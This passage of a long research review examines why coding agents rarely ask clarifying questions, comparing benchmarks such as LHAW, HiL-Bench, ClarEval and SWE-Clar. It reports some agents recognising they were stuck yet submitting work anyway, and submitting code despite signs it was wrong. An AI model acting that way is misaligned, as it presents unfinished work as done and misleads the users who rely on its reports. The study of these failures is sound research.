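This is the only evidence here that comes from changing a model's training and observing the effect, but it has limits. After preference training, the Mistral model matched human speakers less closely, but it did not ask fewer clarifying questions. They made up 0.5% of its messages after imitation training and 0.9% after preference training, a difference well within the margin of error, compared with 3.1% of people's messages. The clearer fall was in follow-up questions, from 20% to 16%. The models were also small, and Shaikh and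 colleagues tested them only on the emotional support conversations. Programmers judging two responses to a coding request may also prefer finished work, but the study did not test that.

### Other explanations

Instructions could partly explain why agents don't ask questions. A vendor's prompt may tell an agent to work without interrupting the user, and a model that follows instructions will then stop asking, however it was trained. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave their models no instructions about interaction in one condition, and the models still worked without asking. Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only a short instruction to play a role. When they added an instruction to ask when necessary, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of messages in the emotional support conversations, well above the human rate of 28%. But the questions came at different points from those where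 people asked. So a prompt can change how often a model asks without making it much better at choosing when to ask.

An agent may also fail to notice that anything is missing. Trinh and colleagues gave agents incomplete tasks and a tool for asking a simulated human, and had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that information was missing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed. In 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

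Failure to notice missing information is thus a good explanation for the GPT models' failures but a poor one for many of Claude's. A model that had learned that a submission might score and a question never does would submit even when it knew something was missing. But another model classified the failures by reading the transcripts, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. The two explanations can also both be true, since training gives a model little reason to learn to notice gaps if its score never depends on noticing them.

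A third possibility is that models ask little because of the text they learn from. Public code is mostly finished work, and the conversations that shaped it are often stored elsewhere or lost. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.8% of the example conversations they used for imitation. Before any preference training, their Mistral model asked clarifying questions about one-sixth as often as people did. Preference training cannot have caused that shortfall, so the earlier text plausibly caused at least part of it.

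### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start with one model that has had no reinforcement learning or preference training, and measure how often it asks clarifying questions about incomplete coding requests when a user is available to answer. If it almost never asks, they would first have to show it examples of questions, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

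They would then train two copies by reinforcement learning on the same incomplete tasks, scoring only the final code and giving no bonus for asking questions. One copy would work alone, and the other would have a simulated user who answers questions. Afterwards, both copies would attempt new incomplete tasks with a user present, under prompts that forbid questions, invite them or do not mention them. Each copy would also separately list what a request leaves out, to test whether it can notice gaps it does not ask about.

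| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Scoring during training | The copy trained alone asks less than the original model, and the copy trained with a user asks more |
| Instructions | The two copies ask about equally often, and the ask rate depends mainly on the prompt |
| Failure to notice | The gaps that a copy does not ask about are also missing from its list |
| Text | The original model already asks rarely, and training alone lowers the rate little further |

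A third copy, trained only on fully specified tasks, would test whether the habit of not asking spreads to incomplete requests. This copy would have no good reason to ask anything during training. If it also asked less than the original model when a new request lacked something important, training on benchmarks as carefully filtered as SWE-bench Verified could be enough to produce unstated assumptions.

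## Experiments that remove information and watch whether agents ask

To find out whether agents ask when they should, researchers need requests whose gaps they know. They usually create them. They take a task that agents can already solve, remove some facts from its description, and supply a simulated user, a language model or script that holds the missing facts and answers the agent's questions. They then compare three conditions:

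- the agent has the complete description
- facts are missing and the agent has nobody to ask
- facts are missing and the agent can ask the simulated user

Suppose the complete importer request says that rows with the same tax number belong to the same customer, and the damaged request omits it. If agents pass the hidden tests 90% of the time with that sentence and 30% without it, removing it lowers the pass rate by 60 percentage points. If the pass rate rises to 50% when agents can ask a user questions, asking recovers a third of the loss. The rest of the task stays the same, so the differences come from the missing fact and the chance to ask about it.

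### Choosing facts that matter

Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the information in it. One payroll task in LHAW, Pu and colleagues' collection of damaged tasks, originally included an instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The damaged version omits that instruction but still includes the names of both files and a request for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, so an agent could easily work out what to do.

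Pu and colleagues therefore used agents' own attempts to find out which gaps matter. They started from tasks in three benchmarks and had a language model pick out phrases to remove. It sorted the phrases into four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | Example of a damaged request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary", with no subject or length |
| Constraint | Which rules or limits to follow | "List top customers", with no definition of "top" |
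| Input | Where to find the data | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team", with several teams |

Agents then attempted each variant several times. Let c be the number of successful attempts, and let S be the set of distinct end states, where an end state is the combination of checks that an attempt passed and failed.

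- A variant is outcome-critical if c = 0, so every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if c > 0 and S has more than one member, so results vary.
- It is benign if c > 0 and S has only one member, so every attempt succeeds.

Sometimes deleting information creates a different task, and every attempt fails in the same way. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", agents will return everyone, which is a correct response to the shorter request. Pu and colleagues used a language model to identify such cases and discarded them.

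Of the 285 released variants, 100 come from SWE-Bench Pro, 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use outside tools and data services, and 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. By the ask-or-guess rule, asking can be very valuable when a gap is outcome-critical but only takes up the user's time when the gap is benign.

### How often agents asked, and what they gained

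Pu and colleagues ran each agent three times on every variant, with and without a simulated user. They measured pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts, and the ask rate, the share of runs in which it asks at least one question. The results for the 100 SWE-Bench Pro variants were:

| Model | Pass@3, complete description | Pass@3, facts missing | Pass@3, facts missing but user available | Ask rate |
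|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The instructions told the agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and that they should use the question tool for missing details. Gemini 3 Flash still asked no questions in 300 runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score with facts missing, so it may have needed a user less than the other models did. It still did poorly on the 31 outcome-critical variants, scoring 45% without a user and 48% with one, compared with 96% on the original tasks. Those variants account for 93 of its 300 runs, and it asked in only about 33 runs in total, so it worked without asking in at least 60 or so runs where the missing fact was likely to matter.

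GPT-5.2 gained the most, but it often asked when it didn't need to. It asked in about 243 runs. At least 150 of these runs were on divergent or benign variants, each of which it had solved without a user in at least one of three attempts. At least 48 were on benign variants, where it had almost nothing to gain by asking.

GPT-5.2's 22-point gain may also be inflated. Without a user, the model solved none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues used its own attempts to sort the variants. The other three models solved between 26% and 45% of the outcome-critical variants without a user. An agent sometimes fails three times through bad luck, so some of GPT-5.2's gain might have appeared if it had tried again without a user.

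The same models asked far more often on other kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas and 79% on TheAgentCompany, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50% and 32%. They may ask less when coding because a codebase gives an agent more places to find an answer, or at least the basis for a plausible guess. It may also be that the models trained on coding tasks with no user. These ask rates fit both explanations.

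The benefit of asking also varied. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's score on outcome-critical variants rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask a user questions. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of runs, but its overall score rose by only 6.5 points.

Pu and colleagues measure this efficiency as gain per question, the improvement in pass@3 divided by the number of questions. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points on SWE-Bench Pro from about 290 questions, or 0.08 points per question. The highest gain per question was 0.24, for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, where it asked questions in only 18% of runs.

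An agent can get a high ratio by asking one obvious question and missing everything else, so it is more useful to compare the gain with the time users spend answering questions. GPT-5.2 asked about 13 questions for each additional SWE-Bench Pro variant it solved. At the importer example's 5 minutes per question, the user would spend about 65 minutes to avoid one 60-minute loss. This comparison is rough because few users would run every task three times, but even the largest gain in the table might not save users time if so many of the questions are unnecessary.

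### Gaps that appear only once the work has begun

An agent can notice some gaps just by reading the request, but others become visible only when it looks at the project. For example, a user might ask for schools with a high overall rating. The request looks complete until the agent opens the database table and finds seven columns with similar names, any of which could be the overall rating.

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench around gaps like this. It has 300 tasks, half of them coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and half database questions from BIRD, which the agent answers by writing SQL queries. Trained annotators added three to five "blockers" to each task. These are gaps that prevent a correct solution and that the agent cannot close by searching. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The annotators edited the code and databases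 as well as the task descriptions. They avoided making blockers out of facts that an experienced developer would guess, such as retrying three times after an error.

The agent can ask a simulated human questions at any point. A language model compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it receives only the words "irrelevant question".

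To test whether agents needed to explore, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the question tool, but no access to the databases or their documentation. It asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself. The test covered one model and no coding tasks, but it suggests that an agent that asks all its questions before opening any files will miss most blockers of this kind.

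### Scoring questions with Ask-F1

An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues score both how many blockers it finds and how many questions it wastes. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

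Suppose the importer task has four blockers: how to identify a customer, what to do with existing duplicates, which name to keep when rows disagree, and whether to accept a row without a tax number. An agent asks how to identify a customer, which name to keep, and where to write the log. Two of its three questions target a blocker, so precision is 0.67. It has covered two of the four blockers, so recall is 0.5. Its Ask-F1 is

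2 × 0.67 × 0.5 / (0.67 + 0.5) = 0.57

A second agent asks 40 questions, four of which cover all four blockers. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.1. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either number is low, so the agent scores only 0.18. An ordinary average would have given it 0.55, nearly as much as the first agent's 0.58.

However, Ask-F1 weights every blocker equally. A question that prevents the importer from overwriting tax numbers counts the same as one about which name to keep, though under the ask-or-guess rule their values would be very different.

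### Results on HiL-Bench

The first evaluation covered four models. In the table, "complete" is pass@3 when the agent gets all the missing information in advance, and "with questions" is pass@3 when the agent has to ask for it.

| Tasks and model | Complete | With questions | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
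| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

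The paper's text gives slightly different figures. It reports coding scores of 64% to 88% with complete information, and best scores with questions of 38% for database tasks and 12% for coding.

These pass rates understate how well the agents ask, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Database tasks have about four blockers each. If an agent finds each one with probability 0.61, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on average, and the blockers are independent, it finds all four in about 14% of runs. With three attempts, the chance that at least one finds all four is 36%, close to Claude's actual score of 39%.

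Ask-F1 doesn't reliably predict which agent will solve more tasks, either. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 1.3% of them, while Claude solved 9.4%. Claude asked about more of the blockers but also asked more unnecessary questions. A user might accept a few of those in return for more finished work.

Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard also includes newer models. GPT-5.5 did much better on coding than GPT-5.4, asking questions about 55% of the blockers and solving 32% of the tasks, compared with 27% and 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, solving 15% of coding tasks. Much of the gap remains, but GPT-5.5's results show that it can shrink quickly from one version to the next.

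### How agents fail when they could have asked

Trinh and colleagues classified failed runs, including some in which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex acted on wrong beliefs. In one run, the request was for mentorship badges, but GPT-5.4 searched for any badge. In another, GPT-5.4 based its query on a column that was documented as missing from the production database. These models asked between 1 and 1.8 questions per task on average, and an agent that is unaware of its mistake has no reason to ask more.

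Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four questions per task and explored at length, but often never took the decisive step. This accounted for 70% of its tool-use failures on database tasks, even when it could ask questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Being able to ask made Gemini less likely to stall and more likely to run a query, but the queries were often wrong.

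Claude Opus 4.6's earlier figure of 45%, for recognising that it was stuck and submitting its work anyway, comes from 9 of 20 failures on database tasks in runs where it had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, the figure was 8 of 20, so the behaviour persisted, but the evidence is only a handful of runs. On coding tasks, Trinh and colleagues found no run in which an agent wrote that the task was impossible. Instead, agents submitted code despite clear signs that it was wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, resubmitted its work immediately when the harness prompted it to reconsider.

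Trinh and colleagues describe these patterns as fingerprints that training has left on each family of models. They did not examine how developers trained the models, and the description of GPT models as rarely asking questions no longer fits GPT-5.5. The patterns may depend more on a model's version than on its family.

### Badly framed questions

Agents that ask questions can still ask them badly. Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for faults in every run that contained a question. The analysis covered more than coding tasks, since it includes 132 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, which asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro. The judge found that GPT-5.2 framed questions poorly in 97% of its runs, asked too many in 38%, and misread answers in 30%. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too few questions, in 31% of its runs. Nearly every type of fault was more common in failed runs. Across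 all models, the share with too few questions rose from 26% to 48%.

The 97% figure mostly reflects the judge's debatable decision to fault agents for combining several questions in one message. The judge's reason was that a user may not answer all of them, but combining questions can also save the user time, as with the four importer questions answered in one sitting.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, treat combined questions as a strength. They altered 750 short programming problems in three ways each, by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. This gave 2,250 problems. The instructions encouraged the agents to ask, and a script supplied the answers. Li and colleagues measured how many of the missing conditions an agent recovered and on which turn of the conversation, on average, it recovered them:

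| System | Missing conditions recovered | Average turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 74.8% | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 |

GPT-5-Coder tended to ask several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the data type, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sort order. The average turn is misleading without the recovery rate, because it counts only the conditions that an agent recovered. Aider, an open-source coding tool, had a low average turn but left about 60% of the conditions unresolved. Recovery rates for the three systems based on GPT-5 models range from 40% to 95%, so the harness may matter as well as the model.

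In a separate test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write code without asking questions. It solved 89% of the problems after clarification and 9% of the ambiguous ones. It did worst on problems with vague terms, solving 6.7%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the problems came with no project files to search. On LHAW's SWE-Bench Pro variants, where agents could search the code, the models still solved 69% to 79% of the tasks with facts missing and nobody to ask.

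### What answers add for newer models

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The experiment includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. The agent reads an incomplete request, inspects the files provided and questions a simulated client, with no limit on how long. It must then build the software without further help, and it passes a task only if the result satisfies every acceptance test.

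GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63%, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. The order of the top three is uncertain because the margins of error are wide with 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra helped create the tasks and tests, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether this gave it an advantage.

To see how much the questions contributed, they tested two smaller models with no client, with a client, and with the complete requirements from the start:

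| Model | No client | Client available | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Even with complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash failed 29%, so a good part of the difficulty comes from the programming itself.

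The agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, but they stopped early. When they began building, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the rest from the files. In a separate test of understanding, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted.

Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents described it incorrectly 3% to 6% of the time. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that malformed data should cause an error, but wrote code that converted the data into a valid empty list instead.

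SWE-Clar shows that when strong models ask freely, they still leave out many questions that would have helped. It cannot show how often these newer models would ask on their own, because it instructed every agent to clarify the requirements before building.

### When the user doesn't know the answer

All of these experiments assume that the user knows the missing fact. Suppose instead that customers complain about checkout timing out, and a shop owner asks the agent to make it retry the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so if the agent asks "what should happen when a payment times out?", the owner may just repeat the request.

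*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 64 tasks built on this pattern, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the code, the records or its own experiments. The user's first request covers at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. If the agent's work fails, a simulated user reports what went wrong, for example that a customer paid twice, and the agent can try again.

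Eight leading models solved 61% to 83% of the tasks when the request listed all five requirements. With the partial request, their success rates on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64% to 11%. As in HiL-Bench, a solution had to meet every requirement to count as a success, which magnifies the drop. The average share of requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol met fell less, from 89% to 49%.

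Feedback helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 30% of the tasks after four submissions. Agents often fixed the particular problem the user reported but missed the rule behind it. Writing a plan before starting did not raise the success rate of any of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested this way.

They also examined 100 failed runs and found that the agent had mishandled the available evidence in 72. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but never changed the code in response. To fix those runs, the agent needed to read its own output and, ideally, tell the user something they didn't know, rather than ask more clarifying questions.

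A low ask rate is evidence of a problem only if the agent could not have found the answer itself. An agent might avoid charging customers twice by checking the payment records, without asking the shop owner anything. Asking the owner about every uncertainty could still leave it charging them twice.

### How far the results apply to real requests

Removing a fact from a solvable task is a good way to measure how much the fact helped. It is much less useful for estimating how often agents go wrong in daily use, partly because researchers choose which tasks to keep.

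HiL-Bench is the clearest example. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90% with all the answers supplied. Agents that never ask are therefore almost certain to fail. The main finding is that agents that could ask recovered little of the performance lost to missing information. However, the benchmark doesn't reward skill at guessing what users want, because the annotators removed the gaps that a skilled guess could fill.

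Damaged descriptions can also read strangely. In one LHAW example, an instruction to centre the contents of a spreadsheet's cells became "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". Nobody would write that, and an agent might notice the gap because the sentence makes no sense. Gemini 3 Flash's pass@3 on office tasks was 30% when Pu and colleagues deleted details and 19% when they replaced them with vague phrases. Real users often write vaguely, yet all 285 released variants use deletion. Users may also omit a detail because it seems obvious, in which case the project is more likely to contain the answer.

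ClarEval provides some evidence that artificial requests can sound natural. Two experts rated 50 of its altered problems at 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.3 for real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. However, people write differently when they post a question for strangers than when they give an agent a job.

Simulated users are easier to work with than real ones in some ways. They answer at once, never lose patience, and have the exact answer that the hidden tests expect, while a real user might give a partial answer, change their mind or be wrong. But simulated users can also be less helpful. A colleague asked about a genuine uncertainty might explain something useful, but HiL-Bench's simulated human replies "irrelevant question" if the uncertainty is not on the list of blockers, and the agent's precision score falls.

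The simulators also make mistakes. SWE-Clar used a second model to review the client's replies before the agent saw them. Based on the percentages that Li and colleagues report, this review found errors or possible errors in about 300 of 4,418 first drafts, or 7%. Without such a review, researchers could blame the agent for following a wrong answer.

The largest gap in this evidence is how often real requests need a clarifying question. Pu and colleagues chose their own mix of variants, and Trinh and colleagues put several blockers in every task, so neither benchmark measures this. Liu and colleagues come closest. In 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, they found that 56% of the first requests omitted something that later proved necessary. But 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project, and asking might not have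 revealed the other 48%, since users may not have known what they wanted until they saw a first version.

The missing number, the share of requests with a gap that only the user can fill, affects how often an agent should ask. If it is one in three, an agent like GPT-5.2, which asked in 81% of runs, might be worth the interruptions. If it is one in fifty, most of GPT-5.2's questions would waste the user's time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to work without asking would look far more reasonable.

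## Experiments that invite agents to ask

In the experiments so far, some agents did not use a question tool and others asked far too many questions. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this, and it is the easiest thing for a developer to change because it requires no training. Several research groups have varied the wording, or added separate software that looks for missing information, and counted the useful and needless questions that resulted.

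### What answers are worth when asking is compulsory

Vijayvargiya and colleagues started from the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o shorten each issue and told it to leave out the details an agent would need to solve it. On average, only about 18% of an issue's words and 9% of its specific names survived. Agents then worked in three conditions:

- with the full issue and the developers' comments on it
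- with the shortened issue and nobody to ask
- with the shortened issue and a simulated user, who held the full issue, the comments and the names of the files to change

In the last condition, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back useful details and instructed it to ask for them in at most three exchanges. This instruction was not enough for Qwen 3 Coder, so the researchers added a stage in which it could only write questions.

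The paper reports that interaction improved performance by "up to 74%". This is the relative gain for Claude Haiku 3.5, which solved 26.8% of the issues with a user. That implies it solved about 15.4% without one, a gain of about 11 percentage points. With a user, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which solved 39.6%, both reached roughly 80% of the scores they got when given the full issue. Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 59% and 54% of theirs, but both were weak at coding and solved only about 7% and 5% of the issues even with a user's answers. For Qwen 3 Coder, the paper's text gives 46% with a user, but a table of the same runs implies between 52% and 55%.

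Because the agents had no choice about asking, these results measure how much answers help an agent that gets them. A developer who adds a question tool but lets the agent decide when to use it should expect a smaller benefit.

The simulated user was also unusually well informed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got file locations from it on 9% of the issues and solved 60% of those, compared with 38% of the rest. Deepseek-v2 solved 13% of issues with file locations and 5% without them, and the 5% was lower than its score with nobody to ask. People who report bugs often don't know which file is responsible, so part of this benefit would disappear with many real users.

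### Three wordings of the same invitation

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues let the agents decide whether to ask. Each agent received either a full issue, which should need no questions, or a shortened one, which should. The prompt invited questions in one of three ways:

- **Neutral:** ask if anything is unclear, and otherwise go ahead.
- **Moderate:** check carefully that all the key information is there before starting, and don't hesitate to ask.
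- **Strong:** asking questions is critical to success.

In the table, "missed" is the share of shortened issues where the agent did not ask a clarifying question, and "needless" is the share of full issues where it asked one.

| Model | Neutral: missed / needless | Moderate: missed / needless | Strong: missed / needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
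| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer necessary questions and asked fewer needless ones when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. With the moderate wording, the share of incomplete issues that Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about fell from 81% to 9%, but it also asked about roughly a quarter of the complete issues. The strong wording led it to ask more needless questions without reducing the number it missed.

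Llama asked about full issues almost as often as shortened ones (93% versus 94% under the strong wording), so a question from it gave the user almost no indication of whether the request had a gap. Deepseek-v2 asked less often the more strongly the prompt urged it to ask. The paper calls this counterintuitive and does not explain it. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording.

Most of the models couldn't reliably tell the full issues from the shortened ones, even though the two looked so different that length alone would have been enough. But the experiment counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns. An agent that read code for ten turns and then asked a good question would have been scored as if it hadn't asked, so the figures may understate the performance of agents that explore first.

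Real requests can contain as little detail as the shortened issues, although those are extreme. One original SymPy issue is a request for "ASCII printing for Singularity Function", with no detail except that someone needs to implement it.

All six models are at least a year old. Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on newer ones with ClarifyCodeBench, a benchmark of small programming tasks. They used 419 incomplete tasks, each with a list of questions the model should ask, and 80 complete ones. The prompt let the model either ask or write code, with a limit of five questions. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the listed questions, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. But 59% of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask were on the list. Much like Claude Sonnet 3.5 under the neutral wording, it asked rarely and usually with good reason. These newer models still miss most of the questions they should ask,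 though the test used a low reasoning setting, and a higher one might change the result.

### Reading the code before asking

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, the models also differed in what they asked. One shortened issue was about `InheritDocstrings`, a part of the astronomy library Astropy that copies documentation from one class to another but failed to do so for properties. Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, and Deepseek-v2 asked whether any existing tests demonstrated the problem. The user couldn't answer either question. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the code was, which it could have found by searching.

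On another issue, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method failed when given bytes instead of text. The user replied that it was `Header.fromstring`. The question was good because a user who had hit the error could answer it, and the shortened issue gave the agent little to search for.

To compare the models, the researchers converted the shortened issue and everything the agent knew after asking questions into two lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They used the distance between the lists to measure how much the agent had learned.

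| Model | Questions per issue | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 0.171 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 0.136 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 0.101 |

Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with a third fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to its exploring the code first and asking only about what it couldn't find. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked questions immediately, including some about details that were in the code.

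The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with Qwen 3 Coder isn't quite fair. The researchers forced that model to write questions before doing anything else, so it couldn't explore first. The measure of information also counts everything the user said, whether or not it helped. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained equal amounts of information, yet Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Much of that difference probably comes from how well each model programs.

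Exploring can also make a question unnecessary. In a run with nobody to ask, Qwen 3 Coder had to fix how a program interpreted two-digit years. The shortened issue did not give the correct rule. The model recalled the relevant internet standards, decided that the existing cutoff of 70 was arbitrary, and wrote a correct solution. As with GPT-5.2 and the Django parameter, this worked because the answer was public knowledge.

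### Telling the agent how busy the user is

The ask-or-guess rule depends on the cost of a question, which an agent can't observe. Pu and colleagues tested whether telling it helps. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of LHAW's 100 MCP-Atlas variants with the original prompt, and again with three versions that added a note about the user:

- A "supervisor" is sitting with the agent, waiting to answer questions. The note ends "Do not guess."
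- A "standard" user is doing other work but is available.
- A "busy executive" should be interrupted only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure. For minor details, the agent should make a reasonable assumption.

Each task has several checks, and without a user the agent passed 39.3% of them on average.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checks passed (percentage points) |
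|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| None (original prompt) | 186 | 23.3 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

The first questions each saved far more time than the later ones. A gain of 16.7 points over 300 runs is equivalent to about 50 complete runs. At the importer example's figures of 5 minutes per question and 60 minutes per failure, the executive would spend about 620 minutes answering questions to save 3,000. The supervisor's prompt led to 80 more questions than the original, which would take another 400 minutes to answer and save about 414. Adding "Do not guess" therefore roughly breaks even, though the 2.3-point difference behind that estimate could be due to chance.

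The agent's questions also depended on how much the missing information mattered. It asked about one question per run on outcome-critical variants under the supervisor note. On benign variants under the executive note, it asked 0.22 per run, so it still sometimes interrupted the busy executive when a guess would have been good enough.

The executive note nearly restates the ask-or-guess rule in plain English, since it tells the agent to consider what happens if it guesses wrong. That may be why it kept 72% of the original prompt's gain with 67% of the questions. The saving is modest, though, and Pu and colleagues did not try these notes on coding tasks. For coding, it would be more useful to know whether "Do not guess" helps on SWE-Bench Pro, where the same model rarely asked, than whether it helps an agent that already asks often.

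### Planning and reflecting first

An agent that writes a plan has to spell out each step, which might reveal what it doesn't know. Pu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on LHAW's 85 office variants. They compared an ordinary agent, CodeAct, with three others: ReAct, which writes down a thought before each action; Reflexion, which acts and then assesses its own work; and Plan & Execute, which writes a plan and carries it out step by step.

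| Strategy | Ask rate, all variants | Ask rate, benign variants | Questions per run that asked | Pass@3 with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 73% | 58% | 1.8 | 40.3% |
| ReAct | 69% | 61% | 1.9 | 38.5% |
| Reflexion | 68% | 55% | 2.1 | 40.0% |
| Plan & Execute | 80% | 88% | 2.5 | 37.3% |

The planning agent asked the most questions, but many were needless. It asked in 88% of runs on benign variants but in only 77% on variants where the missing fact was essential. It had the lowest success rate of the four agents.

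Pu and colleagues report that planning and reflection did best on the essential gaps alone, solving 18.4% and 17.9% of variants once the agent could ask. The other two strategies both solved about 17.5%. There are only 40 such variants, so one percentage point is less than one task. The ask rates are also uncertain, because the paper's main results give 87% for what appears to be the same CodeAct setup.

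GPT-5.2 was a poor candidate for planning because it already asked too many questions. Planning might be more useful for a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asks any while coding, but the experiment did not test such a model.

### A second agent that watches for gaps

Software around the model can also separate the search for missing information from the programming. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divide the work between two agents. The main agent explores the project and edits the code. An intent agent reads the record of the main agent's work so far and checks whether any information is missing. If it finds a gap that matters, it has the system ask the user.

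On the importer, the main agent might read the database schema, find both an email column and a tax number column, and start writing code that matches customers by email. The intent agent, which writes no code, would see that the request doesn't specify which column identifies a customer, and could call for a question before the main agent continued.

Edwards and Schuster tested the arrangement on underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the OpenHands harness and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two-agent system solved 69.4% of the tasks, and a single agent that could also ask solved 61.2%. Vaughan (2026), in a blog about Codex, lists further results:

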